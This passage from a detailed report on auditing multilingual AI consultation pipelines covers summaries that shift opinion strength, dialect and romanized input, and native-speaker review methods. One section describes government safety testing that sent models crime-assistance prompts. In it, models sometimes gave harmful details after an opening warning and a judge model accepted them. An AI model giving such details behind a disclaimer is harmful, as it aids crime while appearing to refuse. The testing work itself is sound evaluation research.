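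Standard quality scores are unlikely to catch this reliably. Native speakers rated 416 of the English translations in VakyArth, and their ratings correlated at 0.86 with COMET, an automatic measure. The correlation for implied meaning was 0.83, but Singh and colleagues found fluent translations that missed the point and still scored well. Only one person per language rated the translations, so the correlations are uncertain.

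### Experiments on summaries and rewriting

The best evidence of hardening comes from English scientific and medical text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. A sixth model judged whether each rewrite or its original sounded more certain. The models changed the certainty of scientific findings in 37.5% to 64% of cases even when they only had to paraphrase them, and in up to 75.3% when they rewrote them as news.

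Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In the scientific sentences, four of the five models raised it for 50–75% of the least certain statements and lowered it for 20–50% of the most certain ones. They therefore moved statements from both ends of the scale towards the middle, but did so more often with the tentative ones.

These judgments are hard for people too. In a check with 129 human raters, agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge model agreed with the human consensus better than the average rater did, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single verdict.

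Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A consultation pipeline that translates, condenses and then summarises a statement also rewrites it several times. Instructing the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40% of the scientific sentences still changed. An auditor who looked only at the average shift would miss most of these changes because they nearly cancel out.

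Summaries of medical records show a similar tendency. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three models kept only about half of the uncertain statements when they summarised clinical text. They preserved the uncertainty in 43–46% of the statements they kept, and most of the errors turned a possibility into a definite statement. A more guarded prompt raised the share with uncertainty preserved to 56–63%.

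A summary can also harden a claim by making it broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original articles and abstracts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if, for instance, it described a result about the study's participants as a fact about people in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, while the Claude models did so least. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in those by human experts. Explicitly asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds.

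In a consultation, the equivalent would be turning "the two clinics I use are too slow" into "clinics are too slow". But all of these studies use scientific or medical text, where authors hedge by convention, so the results may not carry over to comments in which people say what they want.

Reviews and interviews are closer to that kind of text, and the main change in their summaries is often a shift towards neutral. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews in English, then classified each text and summary as positive, neutral or negative. GPT-3.5 changed the category of 16% of the reviews. Of all reviews, 11.3% went from positive or negative to neutral, 3.1% went from neutral to positive or negative, and 1.6% switched between positive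 and negative.

Few of the reviews may have been neutral to begin with, which could explain part of that imbalance, because only neutral reviews can shift away from neutral. For the news interviews, the same model's shifts were almost balanced, with 13.1% towards neutral and 11.5% away from it. The four models are also small or old by current standards.

Sentiment words can be a misleading measure of an opinion's strength, because a text can use more emotional language while taking a less definite position. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 100 people in which extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on whether money brings happiness. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. In a separate test, models that revised 86 student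 essays roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative language. Both experiments were in English and concerned help with writing, not summaries.

#### Beyond English

Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, had a small Qwen model summarise the Japanese transcripts of 74 long health videos. Words expressing certainty and words expressing doubt both made up a smaller share of the summaries than of the transcripts. Emotion words fell from about 4.4% of the text to 3.5%, and conversational hedges like *kamo* ("might") also became rarer.

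These losses may have affected a later stage, where another model recognised 63 of the 64 misleading videos from the full transcripts but only 32 from the summaries. The summaries had also lost content, so the missing hedges and emotion words may explain only part of the drop. Selecting the relevant sentences without rewriting them did not significantly change the words for certainty and doubt, and the model then recognised 55 of the 64.

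Researchers have to summarise the same material in several languages to find out whether the loss is equal across them. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, using news articles and Reddit posts in eight languages and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The summaries kept 75% of the original spread of sentiment in English (0.54, down from 0.72) and about 63% in Hungarian (0.40, down from 0.64). Finnish and Arabic were close to Hungarian.

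An auditor would worry about this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The texts in the other seven languages were machine translations from English, and an automatic classifier measured the sentiment. If the classifier is less sensitive to Hungarian, or the models write worse Hungarian summaries in general, the gap may have little to do with strength of opinion.

By contrast, *Preserving What Matters* (2026) found little difference between languages in how faithful summaries were. It tested summaries of screenshot text that professionals had translated from English into nine other languages. For each family of models, the average faithfulness score varied by at most 0.12 points between languages, and all the scores for avoiding invented content were between 9.95 and 10. But such high scores leave little room for differences, and a summary can be faithful in this general sense while turning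 "never" into "preferably not".

### A graded-strength test

An auditor can measure strength directly with families of statements that express the same opinion at different strengths. One Spanish family for the ministry might be:

1. *Tengo algunas dudas* ("I have some doubts")
2. *Preferiría que no lo hicieran* ("I would prefer them not to do it")
3. *Estoy en contra* ("I am against it")
4. *Estoy totalmente en contra* ("I am totally against it")
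5. *No lo aceptaré jamás* ("I will never accept it")

Native speakers rate the strength of each original from 0 to 100, without seeing the intended order. The pipeline then processes the statements separately, and readers who haven't seen the originals rate the output. The auditor does the same with an English family. The test needs families that support the plan and families that oppose it, and it should include polite and indirect refusals that native speakers consider firm.

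Three scores describe the result:

order kept = pairs still in the right order ÷ all pairs

average shift = average rating after − average rating before

range kept = (strongest − weakest, after) ÷ (strongest − weakest, before)

Here "strongest" and "weakest" are the statements that ranked highest and lowest before processing. The ratings might look like this:

| Statement | Before, both languages | After, English | After, Spanish |
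|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 36 |
| 2 | 35 | 37 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 61 |
| 4 | 80 | 76 | 59 |
| 5 | 95 | 87 | 74 |
| Order kept | | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average shift | | −1 | −1 |
| Range kept | | 84% | 48% |

The average shift is the same for both languages, and the order is almost intact in Spanish, but the Spanish statements have lost more than half of their range. This result could occur by chance in a single family, so the auditor should average the scores over a few dozen families. Rewording the English statements would again provide a noise floor.

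To test summaries, the auditor can insert 20 strong objections into one copy of the consultation data and 20 mild ones into another. Readers then rate how strong the objections seem in the summary of each copy. If the two ratings are far apart when the objections are in English but close together when they are in Spanish, the pipeline has lost more of the difference between strong and mild objections in Spanish.

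One weakness of comparing ratings between languages is that people may use the scale differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to rate how certain model-written answers sounded. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings to the least certain answers, while Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to the most certain. The expressions of certainty may differ in strength, or the raters may use numbers differently. With 7 to 10 raters per language, the study can't separate these two explanations.

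The auditor can partly avoid this problem by having a professional translate the Spanish family into English. The same English readers then rate both the human and the machine translations, so a difference in ratings can't come from how the readers use the scale. This works only if the human translator preserved the strength of the original, which bilingual speakers would have to confirm.

Ratings of tone also vary a lot between individuals. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025), the average correlation between two raters was only 0.167 for politeness. If strength were equally hard to judge, the reliability of an average over *k* raters would follow from the Spearman–Brown formula:

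reliability = *k* × 0.167 ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.167)

This gives 0.50 for five raters and 0.67 for ten, on a scale where 1 means no random error, so two or three raters per language would be too few.

A judge model would be cheaper. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six ready-made questions about certainty, such as whether a summary leaves out hedges from the source. But a model can miss distinctions that native speakers find obvious. In *LoCar* (2026), judge models confused two similar levels of Korean politeness, and their agreement with people on honorifics was 0.69. Adding a simple check of verb endings raised the agreement to 0.94. Similarity scores are an even worse substitute because they can miss a reversed position.

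### Whether a summary has to lose nuance

A contractor might object that no summary can preserve the strength of opinion in each of 2,000 responses, because one that kept every "perhaps" and "absolutely" would be as long as the responses themselves. Summaries also sometimes tone down opinions deliberately, because officials may want a calm account of an angry debate.

The need to be brief is a good reason not to demand that a summary keep 100% of the range, but it applies equally to both languages, so it doesn't justify keeping 84% for English and 48% for Spanish. If the ministry accepts some loss, statements of equal strength should lose about the same amount in each language.

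A pipeline treats languages equally only if the same opinion loses the same amount of strength in each, however speakers phrase it. A rule that ignores every objection without an explicit "no" would remove more opposition in a language whose speakers usually refuse indirectly, even if it were applied identically to every language. Equal loss can still be too much, for instance if every strong objection becomes "some concerns".

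The ministry could also report strength of opinion separately from the summary, by rating how strong each statement is in its original language and publishing the distribution of ratings for each theme. Readers would then see "people had concerns" next to the number who said they would never accept the plan. Quoting participants directly would also help, though quotations from Swahili speakers would still depend on the translator.

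## Dialect, mixed-language and romanized input

A pipeline can handle a statement properly only if it recognises the language, and many people write in ways that make this difficult. Three forms are especially common:

- A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language with its own vocabulary and grammar. In African American English, "I ain't doing no dishes" has two negatives but means "I'm not doing any dishes".
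- Code-switching means changing language within a statement. A Tagalog speaker might write *Okay lang sa akin ang AI, basta doctor pa rin ang magde-decide* ("AI is fine with me, as long as a doctor still decides").
- Romanized text is a language typed in Latin letters when its standard script is a different one, such as Hindi *aap kaise hain* ("how are you?").

One message can combine several of these features. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a WhatsApp message to a maternal health service in India: *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*. The message asks what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy, in romanized Hindi with an English word and several missing vowels. The health ministry's four languages all use Latin letters, so the ministry would receive romanized text only if it added a language such as Hindi or Arabic.

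### Why parallel sets miss it

Professional translators normally write the standard language, so the audit sets they produce contain almost no dialect, mixed-language or romanized text. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) notes that three widely used multilingual benchmarks have no romanized text at all. But Khullar and colleagues found that real users romanized 702 of 860 Hindi messages (82%) and 383 of 523 Telugu messages (73%) in a sample sent to the Indian health service.

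Translators can write test prompts in formal language even when they know that users might write informally. For the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), in which government AI institutes tested models in ten languages, a Canadian team translated prompts into formal Farsi. The team acknowledged that native speakers might type to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. Similarly, the ministry's pipeline could pass a test on 200 items in textbook Tagalog and still misinterpret what people write when they mix Tagalog with English.

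### The wrong language, or none

Problems often start at language identification. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) tested four widely used identifiers, each of which always outputs exactly one language. They used software to convert Russian, Bulgarian, Macedonian and Serbian sentences into Latin letters. The identifiers were almost perfect on the original sentences, but three scored zero on every converted set. The fourth still recognised much of the Russian and Bulgarian. People's own spellings are less regular than the software's, so scores on real messages could differ.

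Missing accents did much less damage. Most of the identifiers kept F1 scores above 0.80 on Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese text without accents, which is fairly reassuring about Spanish typed without accents on a phone.

Closely related languages are another source of error. Of the sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Galician, one identifier labeled 97% as Portuguese. But identifiers don't always favor the larger language. Another labeled 62% of sentences shared by Czech and Slovak as Slovak.

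Mixed text has no single right answer, so *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested whether each identifier's two most likely languages were both correct. The best result was 16%, for Basque mixed with Spanish. For English mixed with Hindi, no identifier in the published comparison reached 0.5%. The identifiers usually found one of the two languages, often English.

Language identifiers also did worse on informal writing in a single language. One of the best had an F1 of 95.7 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences but 71.8 on tweets, counting only languages it supports. The two sets cover different languages, so informality may not explain the whole difference. Neither study tested large language models as identifiers.

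A mixed statement tagged as English may skip translation, and one without a tag may be dropped. A wrong tag can also hide the errors it causes. Suppose the ministry's form asks participants what languages they are writing in, and 30 of the 50 Tagalog speakers mix Tagalog with English:

| Participants wrote in | Tagged Tagalog | Tagged English | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog only | 19 | 0 | 1 |
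| Tagalog and English | 12 | 13 | 5 |

The pipeline mislabels 3 of the 31 statements tagged Tagalog and 6 of the 13 tagged English, and it drops the 6 undetermined ones, so it fails 15 of the 50 Tagalog speakers, or 30%. But a report that groups statements by the software's tags would show an error rate of only 10% for Tagalog (3 of 31). It would count the 6 errors in statements tagged English toward the English error rate. If 70 of the 1,400 English statements were already wrong, that rate would rise only from 5.0% to 5.4%.

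### Tokens and standard wording

Romanized text often uses fewer tokens than the same text in its native script, despite its unusual spelling, and so reaches length limits later. *5-Dialects-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) found that romanized versions of comments in five Bangla dialects needed about 0.4 tokens per character, compared with 0.4 to 1.25 in Bangla script. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) describes a method that romanizes Indian languages because this cuts the number of tokens by a factor of two to four.

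Unusual splits may still do harm. In the four open models that Jawad and colleagues trained further, sentences with relatively high token counts when romanized also tended to lose the most translation quality.

A model may also replace a participant's wording with standard language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of them favoured the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Such a change matters little for a label if the meaning stays the same, but it matters more when a model drafts statements for participants to vote on, as in the consultation with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, because the draft may no longer sound like the participants.

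### Cantonese that turns into Mandarin

Normalisation can also spoil the audit items. For the joint testing exercise, the Canadian team used Microsoft's Bing Translator to translate Japanese and English prompts into Cantonese. The team wanted Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters, but the translator often confused Cantonese with Mandarin, and its output contained simplified characters. A native speaker had to edit it heavily. Without those edits, the team would have tested models partly on Mandarin but reported the results as Cantonese, and a pipeline that handles only Mandarin well could have passed.

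The two models in the exercise, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, had a similar problem in that they rarely answered fully in Cantonese. One answered 50% of the prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. But Vij and colleagues report that both models probably understood most of the prompts, so the results are stronger evidence about how well the models write Cantonese than about how well they read it. This matters most for translating audit items and for any summaries that an organisation sends back to Cantonese speakers.

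### Experiments on dialect

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published template for a dialect audit. People from six regions rewrote 400 standard items in their own dialects, producing 2,400 rewrites with the same correct answers as the originals. Ten language models then recognised emotions, judged whether one sentence followed from another and answered two kinds of reading question.

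Scores fell by an average of 2.8 points, but there were large regional differences that an audit with one row for "Vietnamese" would not show. The loss was 6.2 points for the area from Quang Binh to Hue and 1.8 for the south, while northern rewrites, which are close to the standard, scored slightly higher than the originals. Scores on emotion recognition, the task most like labelling opinions, barely changed in four regions but fell by about 6 points in the other two.

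Some of the loss may come from the rewrites. Reviewers judged that 6.5% of them did not preserve the meaning and another 21.4% preserved it only partly. In the central regions, 6.5% of answers went from right to wrong, so even a few faulty items left in the set could account for a noticeable share of those changes. Tran and colleagues also chose sentences rich in words that vary by region, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be in ordinary comments.

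The study of African American English found bigger differences. It used a model to translate real tweets into standard American English, which gave 17,479 usable pairs. The six models gave the two versions different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. To reduce the influence of translation errors, the researchers also analyzed only the tweets that kept the same label after translation into standard English and back, and whose back-translation native speakers found natural. The most consistent model's agreement rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%, so translation errors seem to explain little of its inconsistency.

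Recognising a dialect is a different skill from understanding it, since a reader can understand a Nigerian's comment about clinics without knowing where the writer is from. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify varieties such as Canadian, Nigerian and Philippine English. It argues that a model that can't do this can't reliably understand the user, but that doesn't follow. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes modern models as understanding different varieties of English but answering in standard American English.

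For spoken answers, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, measure robustness as a ratio:

robustness = score on dialect ÷ score on standard language

Speech models scored higher on this ratio when the text models they were built on also scored higher. The ratio needs to appear next to the scores, because a model that is equally bad at both gets a perfect 1.

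### Experiments on mixed language

*Lost in the Mix* (2025) replaced nouns in English test questions with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones. The accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 70% to 66–67%, and a smaller Qwen model lost 3 to 6 points.

The way languages are mixed makes a large difference to model scores. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, inserted English, German, French and Italian into Romanian news sentences and had models decide whether each sentence was satire. Replacing random words lowered scores by an average of 9 points. Replacing whole grammatical phrases, which is closer to how bilingual people write, usually lowered them by less than 3. An auditor who replaces words at random would therefore overestimate how much mixed-language input affects models.

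Older models also tended to err in one direction. Gemma 3 27B mistook 76% of the factual sentences for satire in plain Romanian and 98% after the random replacements. A pipeline with the same weakness might treat a sincere comment in mixed language as sarcasm and record the opposite opinion.

Speech is harder to handle than text. *CS3-Bench* (2025) tested seven speech models on questions in Mandarin and in Mandarin mixed with English, and six of them scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the mixed questions. A good result on typed Tagalog–English comments would therefore be weak evidence that a pipeline handles voice messages well.

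### Experiments on romanized text

Khullar and colleagues had models sort the Indian health messages into "emergency", "non-emergency" and "insufficient information". The last label works much like the ministry's "unclear". The four best models wrongly gave it to an average of 12.8% of the non-emergency messages in native script and 25.2% of the romanized ones. A consultation with the same problem would make people who write in romanized script look undecided.

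People who romanize may ask different questions from those who don't, so the researchers ran a second test in which GPT-4o translated 453 English health prompts into both scripts. The romanized versions still scored 5.4 points lower on average. The gap was still about 4 points on prompts where a judge model decided that the tested system had understood both versions. Models may therefore understand a romanized message and still label it wrongly.

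In the Bangla study, romanization harmed translation much more than labelling. Three commercial models lost 6 to 13 points on BLEU when translating into English, but under 3 points when classifying statements as subjective or objective. This suggests that it is better to label the original text than its translation, although deciding which side a statement takes may be harder than deciding whether it is subjective.

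The two studies seem to disagree about whether the quality lost to romanization can be recovered. Jawad and colleagues used fixed rules to convert romanized text back into Bangla script, recovered almost none of the lost quality and concluded that romanization had irreversibly destroyed information. But when GPT-4o converted the health messages back into native script, its score rose from 75.9 to 80.1 and a Qwen model's rose from 70.5 to 78.0, about level with messages originally in native script. The most likely explanation is that a fixed rule can't determine which of several letters a Latin letter stands for, while a language model can often infer it from context.

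When GPT-4o restored the native script of all romanized messages and then reasoned step by step, it caught 51.7% of the emergencies, down from 64.3%. When it did so only for messages first labelled "insufficient information", it caught 69.3%. The ministry could likewise give a second pass only to its "unclear" statements.

### Where newer models have caught up

The table compares weaker and stronger models on the same material. The studies use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a study.

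| Study and input | Model | Standard form | Other form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues: Vietnamese, Quang Binh to Hue | Qwen2.5 3B | 66.8 | 56.4 |
| | GPT-4o | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| Smădu and colleagues: Romanian mixed with another language | Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 37.0 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 68.1 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 67.0 |
| Jawad and colleagues: romanized Bangla, translation | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 24.6 |
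| | Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 40.1 |
| Khullar and colleagues: romanized health messages | Qwen3-Next 80B | 78.2 | 70.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 78.5 | 75.9 |

For Vietnamese dialects and mixed Romanian, the gap has narrowed to one or two points in the better models, but it is larger for romanized Bangla. In the health study, the five best models lost an average of 1 to 8 points on romanized messages. Losses were generally largest for Nepali, where they reached 24 points across all the models tested. These romanization tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

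In the Romanian study, GPT-5 mini scored almost 10 points lower on mixed sentences that people had checked than on the full synthetic set, and GPT-6 Luna scored almost 9 points lower. Smădu and colleagues suggest that the models were partly reacting to patterns in the synthetic text. But the checked set comes from only 50 original sentences, which may have been harder. Scores on those 50 sentences in plain Romanian would help show whether they were.

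### Grouping and summaries

A statement that is translated or labeled correctly can still be grouped under the wrong theme. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that models represent the same language differently in native and romanized script, even when they can translate both. Hindi speakers who make the same point in different scripts could therefore be placed in different groups. The study did not test opinion clustering, so an auditor would have to check this directly.

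*Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (2020) found that common methods for summarizing tweets by selecting representative ones often under-represented certain dialects. Guiding the selection with a small set of sentences in varied dialects made the results more balanced. This approach doesn't require labeling each tweet's dialect, so it is useful where dialect identification is unreliable. Today's models write new text instead of selecting existing tweets, so the size of the effect may have changed.

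### Building suitable audit items

Real comments make the most realistic test items. The ministry could ask participants in an earlier consultation for permission to reuse their answers, remove anything that identifies them and have speakers agree on the correct label. The Bangla and African American English collections use public posts instead, which are easier to gather but don't involve consent. Public posts also need checking. Native speakers rejected 34% of the candidates for the Bangla set, which came mostly from social media. The researchers also filtered out heavily mixed comments, which would be useful in an audit of this kind.

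A speaker then writes a standard version of each comment. For other items, speakers receive a standard statement and rewrite it as they would type it to a relative. Tran and colleagues recruited writers from each region, made them pass a qualifying test and had two reviewers check every rewrite for meaning and authenticity. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), native speakers similarly rated mixed sentences for naturalness and accuracy.

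Models are poor substitutes for these writers. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-written text used too few of the dialect's grammatical features and tended towards stereotypes. Such text could be easier for a pipeline to process than real dialect writing.

Each item then has three versions, for example standard English, standard Tagalog and Tagalog as people type it. If 10% of labels change between the first two and 16% between the last two, the way people write is a bigger problem than the language.

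Every results table should group statements by the language that participants or item writers declared. It should also keep a row for statements whose language the software could not identify, as the audit of TikTok videos did.

### No single correct version

*Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) shows the same sentence romanized with many spellings, none of them official. Cantonese has no standard written form either, so the Canadian team had to choose a region and script before it began. An audit that uses one spelling per item would partly measure how the pipeline handles that spelling.

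The auditor can have three people type each item independently and count how often the label changes between their versions. This rate is a noise floor for spelling, which the auditor can compare with how often the label changes between the standard and typed versions. A high floor should also be reported as a finding, because it means the labels are sensitive to spelling.

A round-trip check would probably return the mixed Tagalog comment about doctors in standard Tagalog, and chrF would wrongly flag the change. Labels are a better basis for comparison, though people disagree about those too. In the Bangla study, chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.78 on whether a comment was subjective and 0.74 on whether its standard Bangla version was acceptable.

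If speakers can't agree on what a comment means, the auditor should leave it out of the error rate and report how many such comments there were. A pipeline that labels them "unclear" may be right.

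## Review by native speakers

Most of the tests described so far need native speakers to agree on labels, check test items or rate the strength of an opinion. Organisations often arrange this informally, for instance by asking a colleague who speaks Swahili to look over the output. A review that produces an error rate needs more planning, because the rate depends on who reads the statements and what else they see while reading.

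### A joint exercise in ten languages

The government AI institutes whose Cantonese translations needed so much editing also compared automatic and human judgments. Vij and colleagues report that institutes from eight countries and the European Union newly translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise. Two models answered prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then answered the same two questions.

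The prompts tested safeguards, for example by asking for help with a crime, so the error rates don't apply to consultations. The method still applies because the ministry would also ask people who know the language to check a model's labels.

The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in six languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The most common cause was that the judge accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful details. In Farsi the judge also missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer. A model that makes these errors could misread a polite participant who praises the ministry's plan before rejecting it.

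These percentages measure the judge's accuracy less precisely than they seem to. The institutes gave the human label precedence whenever it differed from the judge's, but Farsi and Telugu had only one annotator each, so the 15.0% for Telugu combines the judge's mistakes with those of one person. The four people who reviewed the Korean answers disagreed significantly in several cases, and reviewers sometimes reversed their own verdicts on a second reading.

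Annotators may also be stricter in one language than in another. In one case the French and English answers had similar content, but only the French annotator thought they gave enough detail to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so strictness probably explains a minority of them.

The annotation sheet showed the judge's verdict and reasons beside the column for the human verdict. If annotators tended to go along with the judge, they disagreed with it less often than independent readers would have. The Japanese team recommended hiding this information, and Vij and colleagues call for more diverse annotators, cross-checks and blind testing.

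### What the follow-up changed

The institutes acted on some of this advice in their next exercise, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. It tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in nine languages. The organisers used two judge models instead of one and moved the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, though annotators could still look them up. Annotators had more detailed labels, such as "partial execution" of a harmful task, and recorded separately whether an answer was comprehensible and in the right language.

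Telugu now has a second annotator, who reviewed the first one's work and discussed differences with them. This can catch slips, but it doesn't show how often two annotators would agree when labeling independently.

One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. These rates are higher than in the first exercise, but the tasks and models had also changed, so hiding the verdicts may not be the reason. The Mandarin team reported even higher rates, up to 65% for one judge on tasks involving sensitive information. Some teams compared detailed labels instead of just "pass" and "fail", which may explain the difference. An auditor should define what counts as a disagreement before the review starts.

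### Choosing the reviewers

Besides speaking the language, reviewers need to know its regional variety and the local laws and customs. A Tanzanian reviewer may misread a Kenyan comment that mixes Swahili with English, so the ministry should recruit people from the regions its participants come from. In the first exercise, the Cantonese prompts were in the Hong Kong variety, but the annotator applied the laws and customs familiar to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts pointless, including one that tested whether a model would respect the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, a copyright that had expired in Canada in 2016.

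Reviewers should also know the subject. Someone unfamiliar with clinics might not notice that a translation has confused the order in which patients arrive with how urgently they need treatment.

Political views can affect how people read an ambiguous statement. A supporter of the ministry's plan may read "only if a doctor checks it" as support, and an opponent may read it as an objection. The auditor can ask reviewers for their opinion of the plan beforehand, pair reviewers who disagree, and later check whether their verdicts correlate with their opinions.

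A short qualifying test is useful whatever a candidate's background. It could contain 20 outputs with planted faults and 20 without, to expose both careless reviewers and those who find fault with everything.

### A form with separate judgements

A single accuracy rating would hide the kind of fault a reviewer had found. The ministry could use four questions instead, each with an additional "can't tell" option:

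| Fault | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | Has a reason, condition or proposal disappeared? | No / a detail / something essential |
| Changed position | Is the person still on the same side? | Yes / moved to the opposite side / moved to or from "unclear" |
| Changed strength | Is the opinion as firm as in the original? | Weaker / the same / stronger |
| Wrong attribution | Does the view belong to the right person or group? | Yes / no |

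Attribution needs its own question because people often mention opinions they don't share. If a Tagalog speaker writes that their sister distrusts AI, the output shouldn't present this as the speaker's own view.

Reviewers answer all four questions for the translation. For the label, they answer only the question about position, since a one-word label can't contain reasons. For the summary, they first decide whether the participant's view appears at all. They also need a box for statements that are ambiguous in the original, so that the audit doesn't count a participant's unclear wording as a pipeline error.

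For the Swahili statement about clinics, a reviewer might find that the translation and label are correct but that the summary omits the doctor's final say. The reviewer would then record on the form that essential content was lost at the summarising stage, so the contractor would know which stage to check.

### How professional translators mark errors

Translation researchers use a more detailed scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A trained reviewer marks each faulty stretch of text, gives it a category such as "mistranslation" or "grammar" and rates it as major or minor. According to Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, a common way to score the result is:

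score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

This scoring suits a comparison of translation systems better than an audit of opinions. A translation that reverses someone's position might contain one major error and score −5, while one with six small grammatical slips would score worse, at −6. The ministry would much prefer the second. MQM covers only the translation, so a reviewer would need another form for the label and the summary.

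Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM review can cost up to about ten times as much per passage as just scoring the translation, and for some languages there are no trained experts. In their cheaper alternative, Error Span Annotation, reviewers mark errors as major or minor without categorising them, then score the passage from 0 to 100. They record omissions with a special tag, because they can't highlight missing words.

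Kocmi and colleagues tried this on 13 sets of English–German translations, using bilingual speakers and professional translators. The scores ranked 94.9% of pairs of sets in the same order as an earlier expert MQM review, and a new MQM review did equally well. The ministry could borrow the marking step by having reviewers highlight the words behind each fault on the form, which would help the contractor find the cause.

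In the same study, results also depended heavily on the reviewers. When two groups used Error Span Annotation on the same translations, one marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage and the other 1.00. The gap was wider for MQM, with 0.53 errors per passage in the new review and 3.37 in the earlier one. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the different annotators.

An audit that compares languages nearly always uses different reviewers for each language. If the Swahili reviewers report twice as many faults as the Spanish reviewers, they may just be stricter. To check, the auditor can have all the bilingual reviewers assess the same 40 English statements and their outputs. If the Swahili reviewers find twice as many faults in these too, the difference between the languages is probably smaller than it looked. This is a rough correction, since people may be more lenient in a second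 language.

### What reviewers see, and in what order

Someone who reads the translation first may interpret the original to fit it. A safer order is:

1. The reviewer reads only the original and notes which side the person takes, how firmly and on what conditions.
2. The reviewer reads the translation and completes the form for it.
3. The reviewer does the same for the label and then the summary.
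4. After submitting these answers, the reviewer sees the judge model's verdict, if there is one, and may change an answer. The auditor keeps both versions.

Until the last step, reviewers shouldn't know which system produced the output, whether software flagged it or what another reviewer decided. A ministry that added Arabic should also display each text in its own box, because Farsi annotators in the follow-up exercise found the work much more demanding when right-to-left text was mixed with computer code.

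The evidence on showing reviewers an automatic verdict is mixed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators texts with errors already marked, including false marks that the researchers had added to correct words. On average, reviewers left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English texts and 24.8% in English–German ones. Most reviewers left a smaller share than average, but one left 78.8%.

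However, starting from a model's genuine markings generally improved the reviewers' work. Their ratings came closer to the best available standard, which was the ratings of people who had rechecked human markings. They also spent 12% less time on Chinese–English and 2% less on English–German. The reviewers were experienced professionals and the two automatic systems were reasonably good, so the benefit may not extend to a volunteer checking a weak judge model's work in Tagalog.

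The ministry can show reviewers the automatic judge's suggestions when it wants to find as many faults as possible. Reviewers should work without them when the ministry wants to estimate an error rate or test the judge, because reviewers who adopt the judge's verdicts would make it look more accurate than it is.

Riley and colleagues also found that when reviewers went back over their own markings, they deleted only about 10% of them but added new ones equal to 30% of the original number in Chinese–English and 41% in English–German. A single pass by one person will therefore probably underestimate the error rate, so it would be worth repeating the review for part of the sample.

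### Random and targeted samples

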